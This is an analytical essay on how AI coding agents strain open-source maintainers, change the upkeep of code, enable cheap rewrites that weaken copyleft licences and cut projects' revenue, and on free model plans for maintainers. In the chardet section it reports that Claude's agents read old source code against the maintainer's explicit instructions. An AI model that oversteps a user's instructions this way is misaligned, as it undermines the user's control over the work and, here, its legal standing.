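AI has reduced the work of maintaining code much less than the work of writing it. Maintainers still have to check that a change is correct, including in situations the tests don't cover, that it fits the project's design, and that it does something users need. Once they merge it, they have to keep it working for years, usually without help from the contributor. Xia and Miller (2026) point out in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* that writing and reviewing both used to depend on how fast people could understand code.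 Agents have removed that limit for writing but not for reviewing.

Suppose a project's volunteers have six hours a week for reviews that take half an hour each. They can handle 12 pull requests a week and receive 10, of which five are good enough to accept. Submissions then triple to 30. The backlog grows by 18 a week, so after ten weeks a new submission joins a queue of 180 and waits 15 weeks. If a tenth of the 20 extra submissions are good, the project now receives seven good ones a week. But the volunteers get to only 12 of every 30, so they accept

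12 × 7/30 = 2.8

a week. The project receives more good work than before and accepts little more than half as much.

Much smaller increases can also hurt. In the simplest queueing model, where submissions arrive at random and reviews vary in length, the average time from submission to decision is

1 / (c − s) weeks,

where c is the number of reviews that the volunteers can do in a week and s is the number of submissions. With 12 reviews and 10 submissions, a decision takes half a week on average. With 11 submissions it takes a whole week, so a 10% increase doubles the wait.

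Quick sorting would solve the problem. If a maintainer could tell within five minutes whether a submission was bad, sorting all 30 would take two and a half hours, leaving three and a half hours, just enough to review the seven good ones. Careless work used to be easier to spot, but an AI-written change can look fine until somebody reads it closely.

### What changed in 2025

In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) compare the pressure on maintainers to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker sends a website so many requests that real visitors cannot get through. They first collected complaints from 12 blog posts, 24 Reddit threads and 13 email discussions among people who mentor new contributors. Maintainers described large numbers of poor submissions, contributors who never came back, and burnout. Some suspected that people were collecting accepted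 pull requests for their résumés.

The second part of the study tested these complaints against 1.2 million pull requests and 0.8 million issues (bug reports and requests) from 294 active projects. Each project had at least 5,000 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark. The study used a statistical model to project the weekly pattern of 2023 and 2024 into 2025. The table compares the actual 2025 figures with that projection.

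| | Number of pull requests | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| All contributors | +6.8% | −1.1% |
| Recurring contributors | +6.9% | −3.5% |
| One-time contributors | +5.8% | −18.2% |

The overall share merged fell by less than the share merged in either group, presumably because the study estimated each row separately.

The extra volume came to about 520 pull requests a week, or fewer than two per project. One-time contributors sent only about 25 of them. Kibana, Elastic's data-charting program, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025, an increase equal to about a third of the extra volume. The rise therefore seems to come more from regular developers using agents than from strangers swamping projects.

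The results for one-time contributors support the complaints better. Projects would normally have merged about half of these contributors' pull requests, but in 2025 they merged about 40%. Together with the higher volume, this means projects merged about 13% fewer changes from one-time contributors than normal and left about 25% more unmerged.

Afroz and colleagues could not see who had used AI, so their estimates of its effect include everything else unusual about 2025. If maintainers became stricter that year, the share of pull requests merged would have fallen even if their quality had stayed the same. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the change had come in January 2024. This produced a false effect for issues but not for pull requests, so the results for issues (8% fewer than projected, with a smaller share completed) are less reliable.

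The data also end in December 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then. *From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang et al., 2026) cites an industry report that code changes on GitHub were on course to rise from about 1 billion in 2025 to 14 billion in 2026. Many of those will be in people's own projects, where no outside maintainer has to review them. Averages also hide the worst cases. One organisation told the mentors' mailing list that it had blocked contributors for the first time in its ten years, and another mentor reported that several groups within the Python project were taking the year off because of burnout.

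### How projects have responded

Some projects now restrict what outsiders can submit. According to Afroz and colleagues, the terminal program Ghostty requires contributors to disclose their use of AI and understand the code they submit, and it penalises low-effort AI-generated work. The Linux kernel requires a person to take legal responsibility for an AI-assisted change and label it with an "Assisted-by" tag. It has also moved duplicate AI-generated security reports off its private mailing list. Other projects accept changes only by invitation, reject all unsolicited pull requests or refuse vulnerability reports from outside. Curl stopped paying for bug reports after the share of valid ones had fallen from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty.

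Afroz and colleagues also interviewed 11 maintainers and identified 11 kinds of response. They then asked 229 people who work on open-source projects how likely they were to adopt each one.

| Response | Effort | Likely or very likely to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter automated tests and checks | Low | 73% |
| Closing submissions with obvious warning signs unread | Low | 71% |
| Making contributors show that they understand the change | Medium | 67% |
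| Requiring disclosure of AI use | Low | 63% |
| Asking for a plan or permission before review | Medium | 62% |
| Fitting the AI policy to the project's purpose | Medium | 60% |
| Flagging submissions by signals such as account age | Medium | 58% |
| Using AI reviewers as a first filter | High | 48% |
| Judging the contributor's intent before the code | High | 43% |
| Requiring proof of identity or an endorsement | High | 39% |
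| Sharing the sorting among more people | High | 34% |

The most popular responses are those that take the least work, which makes sense because maintainers are short of time. But each leaves part of the problem unsolved. Automated tests can catch broken code but not unwanted features. Disclosure rules depend on honesty, and a contributor who sends careless work may well ignore them. Such rules still give maintainers a reason to close a dishonest submission without arguing about the code.

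Closing a project to strangers solves the volume problem completely. Afroz and colleagues warn that this saves time now but can lose the project future maintainers, and that current maintainers may not notice the loss for years. They would prefer that projects ask for small signs of real involvement, such as discussing an issue before working on it or explaining which alternatives failed. This takes little effort for a serious newcomer but a lot for someone who sends fifty pull requests, at least until agents can also write convincing explanations.

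They also think platforms such as GitHub should do more. GitHub displays people's contributions on their profiles, which rewards sending many of them, while each maintainer has to handle the resulting pull requests one at a time.

### How agent-written code holds up

Poor code that gets through review creates work later. Several research groups have followed agent-written code after projects merged it. Most found that later commits change it about as often as they change human-written code, or less often. The groups disagree about how many of those changes are bug fixes.

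Xia and Miller followed lines added to 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. Their *hazard ratio* is the chance that an agent-written line changes at any given moment after merging, divided by the chance for a human-written line. For changes of every kind the ratio was 1.11 (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), so there was no clear difference. For corrections, mostly bug fixes, it was 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12), meaning that agent-written lines were 49% more likely to be corrected at any given moment.

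*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) studied 648,959 lines from 215 repositories and found results more favourable to agents. When every pull request counted equally, the ratio for all changes was 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93), which means that agent-written lines lasted longer. Corrections made up about the same share of the changes to agent-written and human-written code. When every line counted equally instead, the ratio for all changes was 0.91 and no longer clearly different from 1.

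Rahman and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show why the weighting matters. One pull request adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and 99 others add ten lines each, which nobody changes. As a result, 91% of the lines have changed, but only 1% of the pull requests have. Counting lines shows how much code people rewrote, while counting pull requests shows what happens to a typical contribution.

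Two more studies found that agent-written code needed no extra upkeep. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 agent-written files with 508 human-written ones and found that the agents' files received about half as many commits in their first month. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and found that no agent's code needed more follow-up work per line than human code. Projects undid changes by OpenAI Codex about half as often as changes by people, but they undid changes by Devin, a more autonomous agent, about 1.3 times as often.

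Much of the disagreement comes from the methods. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed the same code in 88 ways. For agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, almost none of these analyses showed the code changing sooner than human code. For Devin, 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories showed this when the researchers treated every line as separate evidence. But a single commit can change thousands of lines. After the researchers allowed for this, only three comparisons still showed a difference, no more than chance would produce.

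The finding about corrections also depends on how researchers decide which commits are bug fixes. Many search commit messages for keywords, which can lead to serious errors. In the earlier Rahman study, a loose search for "auth", meant to find security work, also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits, which raised the apparent share of testing and security work from 4% to 30%. When the three researchers applied Xia and Miller's method to their own data, the result for corrections changed with the way they classified commits. Xia and Miller's classifier is better than a plain keyword search, though, since it uses a language model for unclear cases and closely matched one researcher's labels on 100 commits.

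Even if agent-written code does need more correction, the difference per line is small. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones. The difference in total fixes grows if agents also increase the amount of code. At these rates, a project that wrote 10,000 lines by hand would have to fix 270 of them. If it used agents and wrote 30% more, as the companies in Chen and Stratton's study did, it would have to fix 520. People still did more than half of the bug fixing on agent-written lines in Xia and Miller's data.

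These studies cover only code that projects accepted, so they don't contradict maintainers' complaints about the contributions they receive. Review may be why the accepted code holds up. Xia and Miller found that for every additional ten percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review, its agent-written lines were about 6% more likely to change, relative to human-written lines. But the six project characteristics they examined explained only 6% of the differences between projects, so much else must matter too. A low rate of change doesn't prove quality either. Sawada and colleagues note that developers may avoid changing agent-written code because they find it hard to understand.

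Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether agents leave behind code that is hard to build on. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, they removed working functions from real projects and had an agent rewrite them until they passed the same tests as the originals. An agent then attempted each later task twice, once starting from the human code and once from the agent's. In 12 of 16 comparisons across four models and four sets of tasks, agents solved fewer tasks when they started from agent-written code. In the worst case, the success rate fell from 45% to 32%.

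Standard measures of code complexity mostly did not explain the difference. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors predicted it better. The models date from 2025 and early 2026. Each attempted every task only once, so some of the gaps may be chance. The models may also have seen the human versions in training, which would have made those versions easier to work with. Still, a maintainer who lets agents build on each other's work for months has a reason to keep reading the code.

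### Maintainers who direct agents themselves

*AI made open source fun again* (Balter, 2026) describes a much happier experience. As a student in 2011, Balter wrote a plugin that manages documents in the publishing system WordPress. It now runs on more than 2,000 sites, including the UK Ministry of Justice's intranet. By 2023 Balter had nearly stopped working on it, because coming back to it always meant an evening of catching up before the enjoyable part. The plugin went 14 months without a release.

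In 2026, up to 7 November, the project received 756 commits, the most of any year, and Balter's agents made 478 of them. Balter read every change they made, about 11 a week. At ten minutes each, that would take less than two hours a week. The agents did chores that maintainers tend to skip, but Balter failed four times before learning how to work with one.

Balter's agents may write no better code than a stranger's, but Balter chooses their tasks and so doesn't have to work out what a change is for or whether the project wants it. Balter also controls the pace and can stop the agents when there is no time to read their code. In the queue example, this keeps submissions below the number the volunteers can review. Developers seem to notice the difference, since the 25 who answered a survey by Fang and colleagues thought other people's AI-generated code was harder to maintain than their own.

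Balter's revival may be unusual. Fang and colleagues also compared 608 projects before and after their developers' first recorded chat with an AI coding assistant. Average monthly commits fell from 19.2 to 7.7, and the average time to resolve an issue rose from 10.5 to 29.4 days. Test results and the share of pull requests merged did not get clearly worse. Adopting AI did not reliably keep these projects active, but it may not have caused the decline, since most were young projects with one developer, which often fade after a busy start.

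### The path from newcomer to maintainer

Many maintainers began with a small contribution to somebody else's project. Balter's plugin survived the years of neglect because of one such person, Neil James, a stranger who reported a bug in one of its features in 2017. James later wrote major features and did most of the work in nearly every year from 2019 to 2024. If Balter had stopped listening to strangers by 2017, the plugin would have lost its future co-maintainer.

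Projects often label easy tasks "good first issues" and set them aside to attract newcomers. Mentors quoted by Afroz and colleagues complain that contributors with agents now take these tasks in bulk. Maintainers who use agents for chores may also leave fewer of them for beginners, who can learn from work that experienced maintainers find boring.

The tasks also taught people. Mentors could tell from a beginner's mistakes what the beginner had misunderstood, and correcting those mistakes was part of the reward for mentoring. When an agent writes the code, mentors can learn little from the mistakes about the person who submitted it. One mentor described this as doing "free work for robots".

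Nobody has yet measured how many future maintainers projects are losing. The fall in accepted work from one-time contributors is only indirect evidence, because that group excludes everyone who came back. Someone like James would count as a recurring contributor. Projects also merged a smaller share of changes from recurring contributors, but the decline was much smaller. A newcomer can take years to become a maintainer, so data that end in 2025 could not show a loss.

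Agents can also help newcomers by explaining an unfamiliar program and getting them past the technical setup. Respondents to the small survey by Fang and colleagues generally agreed that AI makes it easier to contribute. The evidence from repositories is mixed. After adopting AI, the average project in the main group went from 1.4 to 1.7 active contributors, but in a subset of 114 older and larger projects, the share of contributors who were active fell from 88% to 74%. Discussion and review stayed with the same few people. Agents may help people start projects without giving them a reason to join existing ones.

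### Whether a larger budget helps

A maintainer can pay for a model to read submissions first. In the queue example, 30 pull requests arrive each week and seven are good. If an automated reviewer lets through 80% of the good ones and 30% of the rest, the volunteers have 12 or 13 left to review, which is about as many as they can handle. They accept about five a week, as many as before submissions tripled.

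This would not cost much. At the Opus prices used earlier, a ten-step check costs about 60 cents, so 30 a week would cost less than $80 a month. A cheaper model would reduce the bill further, and some maintainers get free access. The filter's accuracy therefore matters more than the budget. In the example, it rejects about 70 good contributions a year, and beginners' unpolished work may be especially likely to be rejected.

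Fewer than half of the people Afroz and colleagues surveyed expected to use AI reviewers in this way. One maintainer told them that "LLMs are very poor at detecting other LLMs". That matters for enforcing a ban on AI-written code but not for finding faults, and antirez already expects frontier models to find faults better than he can. Models are less helpful for deciding what a project should include, because its maintainers may never have written that down.

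As with security reports, a large budget would probably help more if it paid for people's time. Companies that profit from a volunteer project could pay its maintainers to review contributions.

Projects could also publish their automated reviewer's instructions and ask contributors to run the check before submitting. Contributors would then pay to find the obvious faults, and maintainers would receive better submissions. But an agent could keep revising an unwanted change until it passed, and newcomers who can't afford a model would face another obstacle.

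## Copying, rewriting and the reasons to publish source code

Agents have also made it cheap to replace an open-source project. In February 2026 an engineering manager at Cloudflare, a large hosting company, spent about $1,100 on tokens to rebuild most of Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. Rewrites like this weaken licences that require modified versions to stay open, because they do not cover code written from scratch. Some projects may lose more because agents use their software without visiting the pages where the developers advertise paid products. Individuals can also copy projects cheaply, but a company with existing customers usually gains more from a copy.

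### Rebuilding a project from its tests

Vercel develops the Next.js framework, gives it away and sells hosting for the sites people build with it. Cloudflare wanted those sites to run on its own platform, but tools that adapted Next.js's output often broke when a new version came out. Several companies, including Cloudflare, had tried to rebuild the framework and failed. In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner describes rebuilding it in under a week, starting on 13 February.

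Faulkner spent a couple of hours planning the design with Claude, then gave it one part of Next.js at a time. Faulkner merged the new code if it passed the tests; otherwise, Claude read the errors and tried again. After more than 800 sessions costing less than $1.40 each, the new framework, vinext, covered 94% of Next.js's programming interface.

Faulkner gives four reasons for the success. Next.js has thorough documentation, and Claude had learned a lot about Next.js in training. Its developers publish thousands of tests, some of which Faulkner copied directly. An existing open-source tool, Vite, handled much of the hardest work. Models had recently become good enough to keep track of such a large program. Careful maintainers provide documentation and tests to help users and contributors, so the best-maintained projects are the easiest to copy.

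The $1,100 paid for a prototype. Faulkner warned that vinext was experimental, although a US government beta site already ran on it. In vinext's first week, Vercel reported seven security flaws and the security firm Hacktron found 24, according to Bleasel's *The value of open source* (2026). One of them leaked users' sessions between requests. The first beta came about 20 weeks after the rebuild, according to *Cloudflare’s vinext project reaches beta 1*. Cloudflare's *Next.js applications, powered by Vite* (2026) announced a production-ready version on 28 September, seven and a half months after Faulkner's first commit.

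Malte Ubl of Vercel calls a copy like this a "slop fork". In late February, the makers of the drawing library tldraw proposed moving their tests to a private repository, apparently in response to vinext. They also proposed translating the source code into Traditional Chinese to confuse agents. Willison (2026), in *tldraw issue*, took the first proposal seriously until tldraw's Steve Ruiz explained that it was "more of a joke" too. Ruiz said that moving the tests would slow development, and that tldraw's value lay in making good product decisions. (tldraw is not strictly open source, since its licence requires payment for production use.)

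The joke described a real possibility. In October, the developer Theo Browne had agents port the compiler for Microsoft's TypeScript language from Go to Rust. The port passes nearly all of the original's tests.

### Closing the source

Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, closed its source in April. Pumfleet, the chief executive, gives security as the only reason in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, saying that agents can now search public code systematically for flaws. According to FOSS Force, Pumfleet wrote the next day that "Open source is dead". The company kept a smaller version for hobbyists under an open licence and hopes to return to open source one day.

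Hiding the code protects a hosted service better than it protects a program like Windows, because the hosted service's customers never receive a copy that attackers could take apart. Cal.com's old code is still public, but Pumfleet says the production version now differs a lot, including in how it handles logins and data. By closing its code, Cal.com gives up outside help in finding flaws. Discourse, which makes open-source forum software, publicly disagreed with Cal.com's reasoning and stayed open.

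Closing the source may also make Cal.com harder to copy, though Pumfleet does not mention this. Without the current code and tests, an agent would have to work mostly from the documentation and what users can see. Bleasel considers companies like Cal.com the most exposed to copying. Cal.com attracted users as an open alternative to the scheduling service Calendly, and anyone who rebuilds it can offer users an open alternative too.

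### What a rewrite does to a licence

Open-source licences rely on copyright. A *permissive* licence, such as MIT, lets people reuse the code in almost any product, including closed-source ones. A *copyleft* licence, such as the GPL or the looser LGPL, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish it on the same terms. Copyright covers the code and works derived from it, but not what the program does. Someone who independently writes code that does the same thing is therefore not bound by the original licence.

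Programmers have used this freedom for decades. The GNU project rebuilt Unix, and Compaq reproduced the IBM PC's built-in software in 1982. But such rewrites used to take expensive teams months of work, so complying with a copyleft licence was usually cheaper.

The best-known dispute over an AI rewrite concerns chardet, a Python library that detects a text's character encoding. Mark Pilgrim first released it in 2006 under the LGPL. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained it since 2012, says users download it more than 130 million times a month. Chardet's licence had kept it out of Python's standard library, and its old design had become slower as it became more accurate. In March 2026 Blanchard released version 7 under the MIT licence, after Claude had rewritten the library in five days. The new version was more accurate than version 6 and 41 times as fast.

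*The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) reports Pilgrim's objection that Blanchard had no right to change the licence after so much exposure to the original code. In a traditional *clean-room* rewrite, one team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the original writes the code. Blanchard, however, had worked on chardet for over a decade, and Claude had learned its source code in training.

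Claude's agents also read some of the old code during the rewrite. In the most serious case, they read a 567-line file in full, against Blanchard's instructions, while making the new version compatible with the old one. By then they had finished the part that detects encodings. Blanchard himself had written 510 of the file's lines.

Blanchard's main evidence is that versions 6 and 7 hardly overlap. A plagiarism checker that ignores names and formatting found an average similarity of 0.04% between them, compared with over 80% between most earlier releases. Corbet replies that a translation of chardet into Lisp would also score low, yet most people would agree that it derived from the original.

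Blanchard has a better answer to that example, which is that a translation would have kept the old version's structure. The old version ran dozens of detectors side by side, each with its own score, while the new one passes the text through 12 stages that narrow down the possibilities. US courts consider structure as well as wording, after setting aside ideas, standard techniques and anything the task requires.

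Two open-source lawyers lean towards Blanchard's side. Richard Fontana sees no basis for keeping the LGPL, and Heather Meeker thinks Fontana is probably right. No court had ruled on the dispute by the end of October.

If they are right, copyleft restrains only those who find it cheaper to comply than to rewrite. The new chardet has about 4,000 lines. A program of that size would cost $600 to $840 in tokens at the large agent-built projects' rate of 15 to 21 cents per line. A company that finds a copyleft licence even mildly inconvenient could easily pay that, though it would still have to test and maintain the result.

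Cheap rewrites also threaten companies that use copyleft to protect a hosted product. Elastic and Redis adopted restrictive licences after cloud companies began selling their software. Both later made their software open source again under the AGPL, a copyleft licence that lets anyone host a program as long as they share their changes. Ubl argues that slop forks could end this business model, because a cloud company that rebuilds the software from its behaviour would have no changes to the original code to share.

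Agents could help people escape copyleft and also make it harder for copyleft projects to enforce their licences, because it is unclear whether anyone can own the copyright in AI-written code. Blanchard later switched chardet to 0BSD, a licence that imposes almost no conditions, to avoid the question. A permissive project loses little if nobody owns its code, as a reader commenting on Corbet's article observed, but a copyleft project needs a copyright to enforce its licence.

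### When agents use the software and people stop visiting

Agents can also cost a project money without copying it. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) uses an economic model to examine what happens when agents choose and install software for people.

In the model, a developer pays to write a package before knowing how good it will be. The developer then publishes it only if the expected reward covers the fixed cost of documenting and maintaining it. That reward depends on people who use the package directly, because they may read the documentation, hire the author or buy an add-on. People who use it through an agent bring the author nothing. If v is the share of use that goes through agents, the average reward per user falls from π₀ to

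π = π₀(1 − v).

Agents also make packages more useful, by a factor of

(1 − v)^(−1/θ),

where θ measures how readily people switch between using a package directly and using it through an agent. This makes new software cheaper to write, since developers build on existing packages. But existing software makes up only about a third of what goes into new software, so the saving is small. If agents account for 70% of use and θ is 3, development becomes about 12% cheaper while the reward per user falls by 70%.

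The table applies the model's formulas to this case, using Koren and colleagues' preferred values for the other parameters. In the first column, only software developers use agents, and everyone else still uses packages directly.

| | Only developers use agents | Everyone uses agents for 70% of their use |
|---|---|---|
| Packages written | +16% | −74% |
| Packages published | no change | −70% |
| Average quality of published packages | +5% | −5% |
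| Value to users | +5% | −36% |

Developers would keep writing as many packages as before only if the reward per user fell by no more than 11%. This would require people who use agents to bring in at least 84% as much as direct users do, or 84% of income to come from sources that do not depend on how people use the software, such as grants and company contracts. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies share subscription revenue with the projects their agents use, much as Spotify pays musicians.

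The size of the collapse depends on uncertain assumptions. The 70% figure is an illustration, and the estimate of how easily one package can replace another comes from research on video games. If packages could replace each other more easily than the two ways of using them could, users would gain from agents overall.

The model also holds the cost of publishing and maintaining a package constant. The number of published packages is proportional to the reward per user divided by this cost, so if agents halved the cost, the number would fall by 40% instead of 70%. Balter's revived WordPress plugin suggests that agents can make maintenance easier, although poor contributions from strangers add to the work. The model is also of little use for understanding people who publish for pleasure and don't mind how many others use their work.

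The clearest real example is Tailwind, an open-source toolkit for styling web pages. Koren and colleagues found that its downloads kept rising while people asked fewer questions about it on the programming site Stack Overflow. Its creator, Adam Wathan, said that visits to its documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023 and that revenue was down close to 80%. Tailwind relied on those pages to introduce people to its paid products.

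If both figures cover the same period, revenue per visit fell by two thirds, so the drop in visits explains only part of the lost revenue. Another likely reason is that Tailwind sells ready-made page components, which agents can now write themselves.

Supabase, an open-source database company, has done better. Bleasel reports that AI tools create over 60% of its new databases. An agent that uses Tailwind never sees the advertisement for Tailwind's paid products, but one that sets up a Supabase database may bring the company a hosting customer. Agents therefore threaten projects that sell to readers of their documentation more than those that sell a running service.

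### Whether agents import code or write their own

Agents also change how often programmers use other people's packages. Breunig quotes Karpathy, who prefers to have a model reproduce simple functions, whereas the traditional view is that programmers should build with packages as if they were bricks.

In *Why AI coding agents favor token-efficient open source software*, Buytaert expects agents to favour open source. They tend to choose the cheapest way to complete a task, and they can install, run, change and test open-source software without waiting for permission. A closed product may require an account or a contract first, and an agent cannot change its code.

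Karpathy and Buytaert can both be right, because the cheaper choice depends on how much code the programmer needs. If an agent has to read 20,000 tokens of documentation to use an unfamiliar package, the reading costs 20 cents at Claude Fable's input price of $10 per million tokens. Writing a 50-line function instead might take 600 output tokens, which cost 3 cents at $50 per million. Rebuilding a 10,000-line library would cost $1,500 or more at the cost per line of the large agent-built projects.

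Karpathy's preference therefore mainly threatens very small packages. Even for those, the token price leaves out some of the cost, since a programmer who writes a private version has to maintain it and does not benefit when other users pay to find security flaws in the package.

Buytaert expects agents to choose only projects that take few tokens to use. This probably favours established projects, because a model that was trained on material about a library has less to read. It may be harder for a new library to attract its first users, even if it is better. Being chosen also does not guarantee an income, as Tailwind found when its downloads rose but its income did not.

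### Who gains from a cheap copy

Bleasel argues that there are still reasons to publish source code when copying is cheap, because a project's value has always come from things other than the code: the trust that readable code earns, users' freedom to fix it, the community, the hosted version and the people who understand the problem. Next.js has a permissive licence, so Cloudflare could always have copied it for free. Anthropic could also have taken Bun's code for free, so Bleasel concludes that when it bought Bun, which had no revenue, it was paying for the people.

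Agents make some of these things more valuable. A user who cannot program can now have an agent fix a private copy, which makes the freedom to change the code useful to many more people. But agents also make it easier for users to run software on their own servers instead of paying the developer to host it.

Bleasel's argument explains why people still want the original project better than it explains who will pay for it. Tailwind's revenue collapsed when it was more popular than ever, and only a few teams will sell their project to a large company.

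Cloudflare's vinext shows what a large company can do with a copy. A volunteer could have saved the $1,100 by giving up a $200-a-month plan for six months, but Cloudflare also had customers who needed hosting, and it had the money for months of repairs after the first week. Its documentation now recommends vinext as the default way to run Next.js on its platform. In June it also took on the team behind Vite, which vinext depends on. *VoidZero is joining Cloudflare* (You, 2026) promises that Vite will stay open source.

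The developers of the original can end up doing unpaid work for the copy. Cloudflare's agents check Next.js for changes every day, so vinext benefits from Vercel's design work and fixes. Vercel earns money from hosting and can probably afford this. A volunteer project has less protection if a company rebuilds it, follows its improvements and sells the result to customers the volunteers could not reach.

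Individuals gain most when they already have users. Blanchard is right that agents have made rewrites affordable for maintainers as well as corporations. But the new chardet reached millions of machines because Blanchard controlled the name, and people received it as an ordinary update. Corbet thinks a new name would have caused much less controversy. Blanchard considered one but rejected it, partly because some projects would never have switched. A stranger with an equally good rewrite would have had to use a new name.

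Individuals can also copy a large company's product for their own use. An employee of the database company Neon used AI to rebuild its control panel in about half a day for around $100. The copy still depended on Neon's service, as the employee meant to show. Closed products are usually harder to rebuild than open ones because their makers keep the tests private, while open-source projects share theirs with everyone, including companies that publish nothing in return.

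Whether this is a reason to stop publishing depends on what the developer wants. Someone who shares code to help other programmers loses little when a company rebuilds it, and may be pleased. A developer who hopes to make a living from a hosted version has more to lose, and can no longer count on a licence to stop a larger host from offering the same service.

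## How open-source developers get access to frontier models

AI companies now give some maintainers of well-known open-source projects free access to their best models. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered six months of a $200-a-month plan, worth $1,200 per person. Beginners and many authors of small projects don't qualify, and maintainers who do must reapply or pay after six months. At times that year, ordinary users could not get the strongest models at any price, because Anthropic or the US government had restricted them. Free-software advocates also object that programmers should not depend on a service they cannot run or change themselves, even if it is free.

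### Free plans for maintainers

Anthropic opened its programme in February. Willison (2026) gives the original terms in *Free Claude Max for (large project) open source maintainers*. Core maintainers could apply if their public project had 5,000 GitHub stars or a million monthly downloads from npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. Anthropic would accept up to 10,000 people, and it invited others to apply if they maintained something "the ecosystem quietly depends on".

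Stars are a poor measure of importance. The statistics package emcee, which many astronomers use, had only about 1,600 stars. By November, Anthropic had stopped using stars and judged projects mainly by how much other software uses them. The table compares the first terms with the current ones in Anthropic's *Claude for Open Source Terms and Conditions*. *Anthropic offers free Claude Max access to open source developers* (Gülen, 2026) also describes the first terms.

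| | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Claude Max 20x | Claude Ultra |
| Length | Six months | Six months, with a right to re-apply |
| Use of the project | 5,000 stars or 1 million monthly npm downloads | 500 dependent repositories, 100 dependent packages or 200,000 monthly downloads from any public registry |
| Other ways to qualify | Written explanation | Listed maintainer at a recognised foundation; 100 pull requests merged into other people's projects in a year; 20 outside contributors in a year; high "criticality" score; written explanation |
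| Places | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Closing date | 30 June 2026 | None |

Applicants need to meet only one of these criteria, but meeting one does not guarantee a place.

A heavy user can get tokens worth more than the list price of such a plan. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents used over $15,000 worth of tokens in four weeks on subscriptions that cost $800 a month. At that rate, six months of a $200-a-month plan would provide more than $22,000 worth, though few volunteers could keep agents that busy. That amount is over a third of what the top 1% of Ramp's businesses would spend per employee over the same period at October's rate.

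The newer plan, Ultra, may be less generous than the first, Max 20x, which offered 20 times the use of the basic Pro plan, according to Anthropic's *How much does the Max plan cost?*. Anthropic now lists Ultra at ten times Pro's weekly allowance, but the two multiples are hard to compare because Pro's allowance may have changed in between.

Willison's *Codex for Open Source* (2026) reports that OpenAI followed on 7 March with six months of ChatGPT Pro, which also cost $200 a month. OpenAI's own *Codex for Open Source* adds credits for projects that use its models in automated work such as reviewing pull requests. The credits come from a $1 million fund, and OpenAI's *Codex open source fund* sets a maximum of $25,000 per project, enough for 40 grants of that size. OpenAI does not publish eligibility thresholds, but its *Codex for Open Source Program Terms* say that it may consider how widely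 people use a project, how actively the applicant maintains it and the programme's capacity.

When Anthropic's six free months end, recipients who were already paying go back to their old plan at its usual price, and everyone else goes back to the free plan. They can apply again, but Anthropic may change the criteria or close the programme without notice. FOSS Force's *Anthropic’s Claude for OSS Program Adds Codenotary’s immudb* (2026) describes the offer as both a giveaway and a marketing tool. Startups got a longer offer in October, with a free year of Anthropic's Team plan and $1,000 in credits, according to Hale's *Anthropic is offering startups a free year of Claude Team* (2026).

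The time limit drew many complaints in *Codex for open source*, a discussion that EvgeniyZh started on the forum Hacker News in June. One commenter thought the offer might be worse than nothing if a project came to rely on ways of working it couldn't afford afterwards. Falling prices make this less of a problem. If the price of a given level of ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a maintainer could buy it for about 40% less after six months. But a $200 monthly plan would still cost about $120, which a project with no income may be unable to pay.

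### Who is left out

Anthropic's general requirements exclude most beginners. Applicants must be adults, have a GitHub account at least two years old, and have made a public contribution in the past 90 days. The child in purplesyringa's essay would not meet the first two requirements.

Beginners therefore depend on the ordinary plans. Anthropic's free plan does not include Claude Code, Opus or Fable. The Pro plan includes Claude Code and Opus, but subscribers have to buy extra credits to use Fable. OpenAI's free plan does include its coding agent, Codex. In April the Codex engineering lead, whom Willison quotes, promised that the agent would stay on both the free plan and the $20 one. A beginner with no money can therefore practise directing an agent within the free plan's limits.

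The criteria also favour libraries over finished applications. A library qualifies automatically for consideration if 500 repositories depend on it. An application that people use directly, such as an invoice generator, cannot qualify this way because other programs do not import it. The application's author has to attract 20 outside contributors in a year, qualify through other work or write an explanation. Someone who maintains a small application alone may have to rely on the explanation.

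People without a project of their own can qualify for Anthropic's free plan by getting 100 pull requests merged into other people's projects in a year. This could encourage the mass submissions that maintainers complain about. At the median of 7 million tokens each and Ramp's October price, 100 pull requests would cost about $440 in tokens, much less than the plan is worth. Anthropic reserves the right to disregard trivial or automated contributions, but maintainers will already have had to review them.

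Neither company appears to publish how many people it has accepted. In the Hacker News discussion, seven commenters described their own applications to OpenAI. Two had been accepted and five had heard nothing. One of the five maintained a project with five million downloads a month, 25 times the number Anthropic now asks for, and had not heard from Anthropic either. The developer of the invoice generator EasyInvoicePDF, which has about 900 stars, had applied to OpenAI twice. Seven commenters are too few to estimate an acceptance rate, and disappointed applicants may be more likely to comment. Anthropic does not notify people it rejects, so applicants cannot tell a refusal from a delay.

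Some places go to developers whose employers might have paid for access. Codenotary, which sells security software, announced that Anthropic had accepted its database immudb. OpenAI accepted several developers at Discourse, the forum company, according to *Codex for Open Source* (2026). It also accepted O'Toole, who maintains the database rqlite. Popular projects often have a company behind them, so selecting by popularity gives some of the help to people who need it least.

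Another commenter worried that newcomers to large projects would lose a way to take on more responsibility if only the official maintainers had the agent. These projects share their chores among many people, including contributors on the way to becoming maintainers, but the maintainers could not hand over the tasks they now do with the agent. Both companies forbid recipients to share their plan, so a project would have to pay for its contributors' access itself.

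### Foundations, donations and public models

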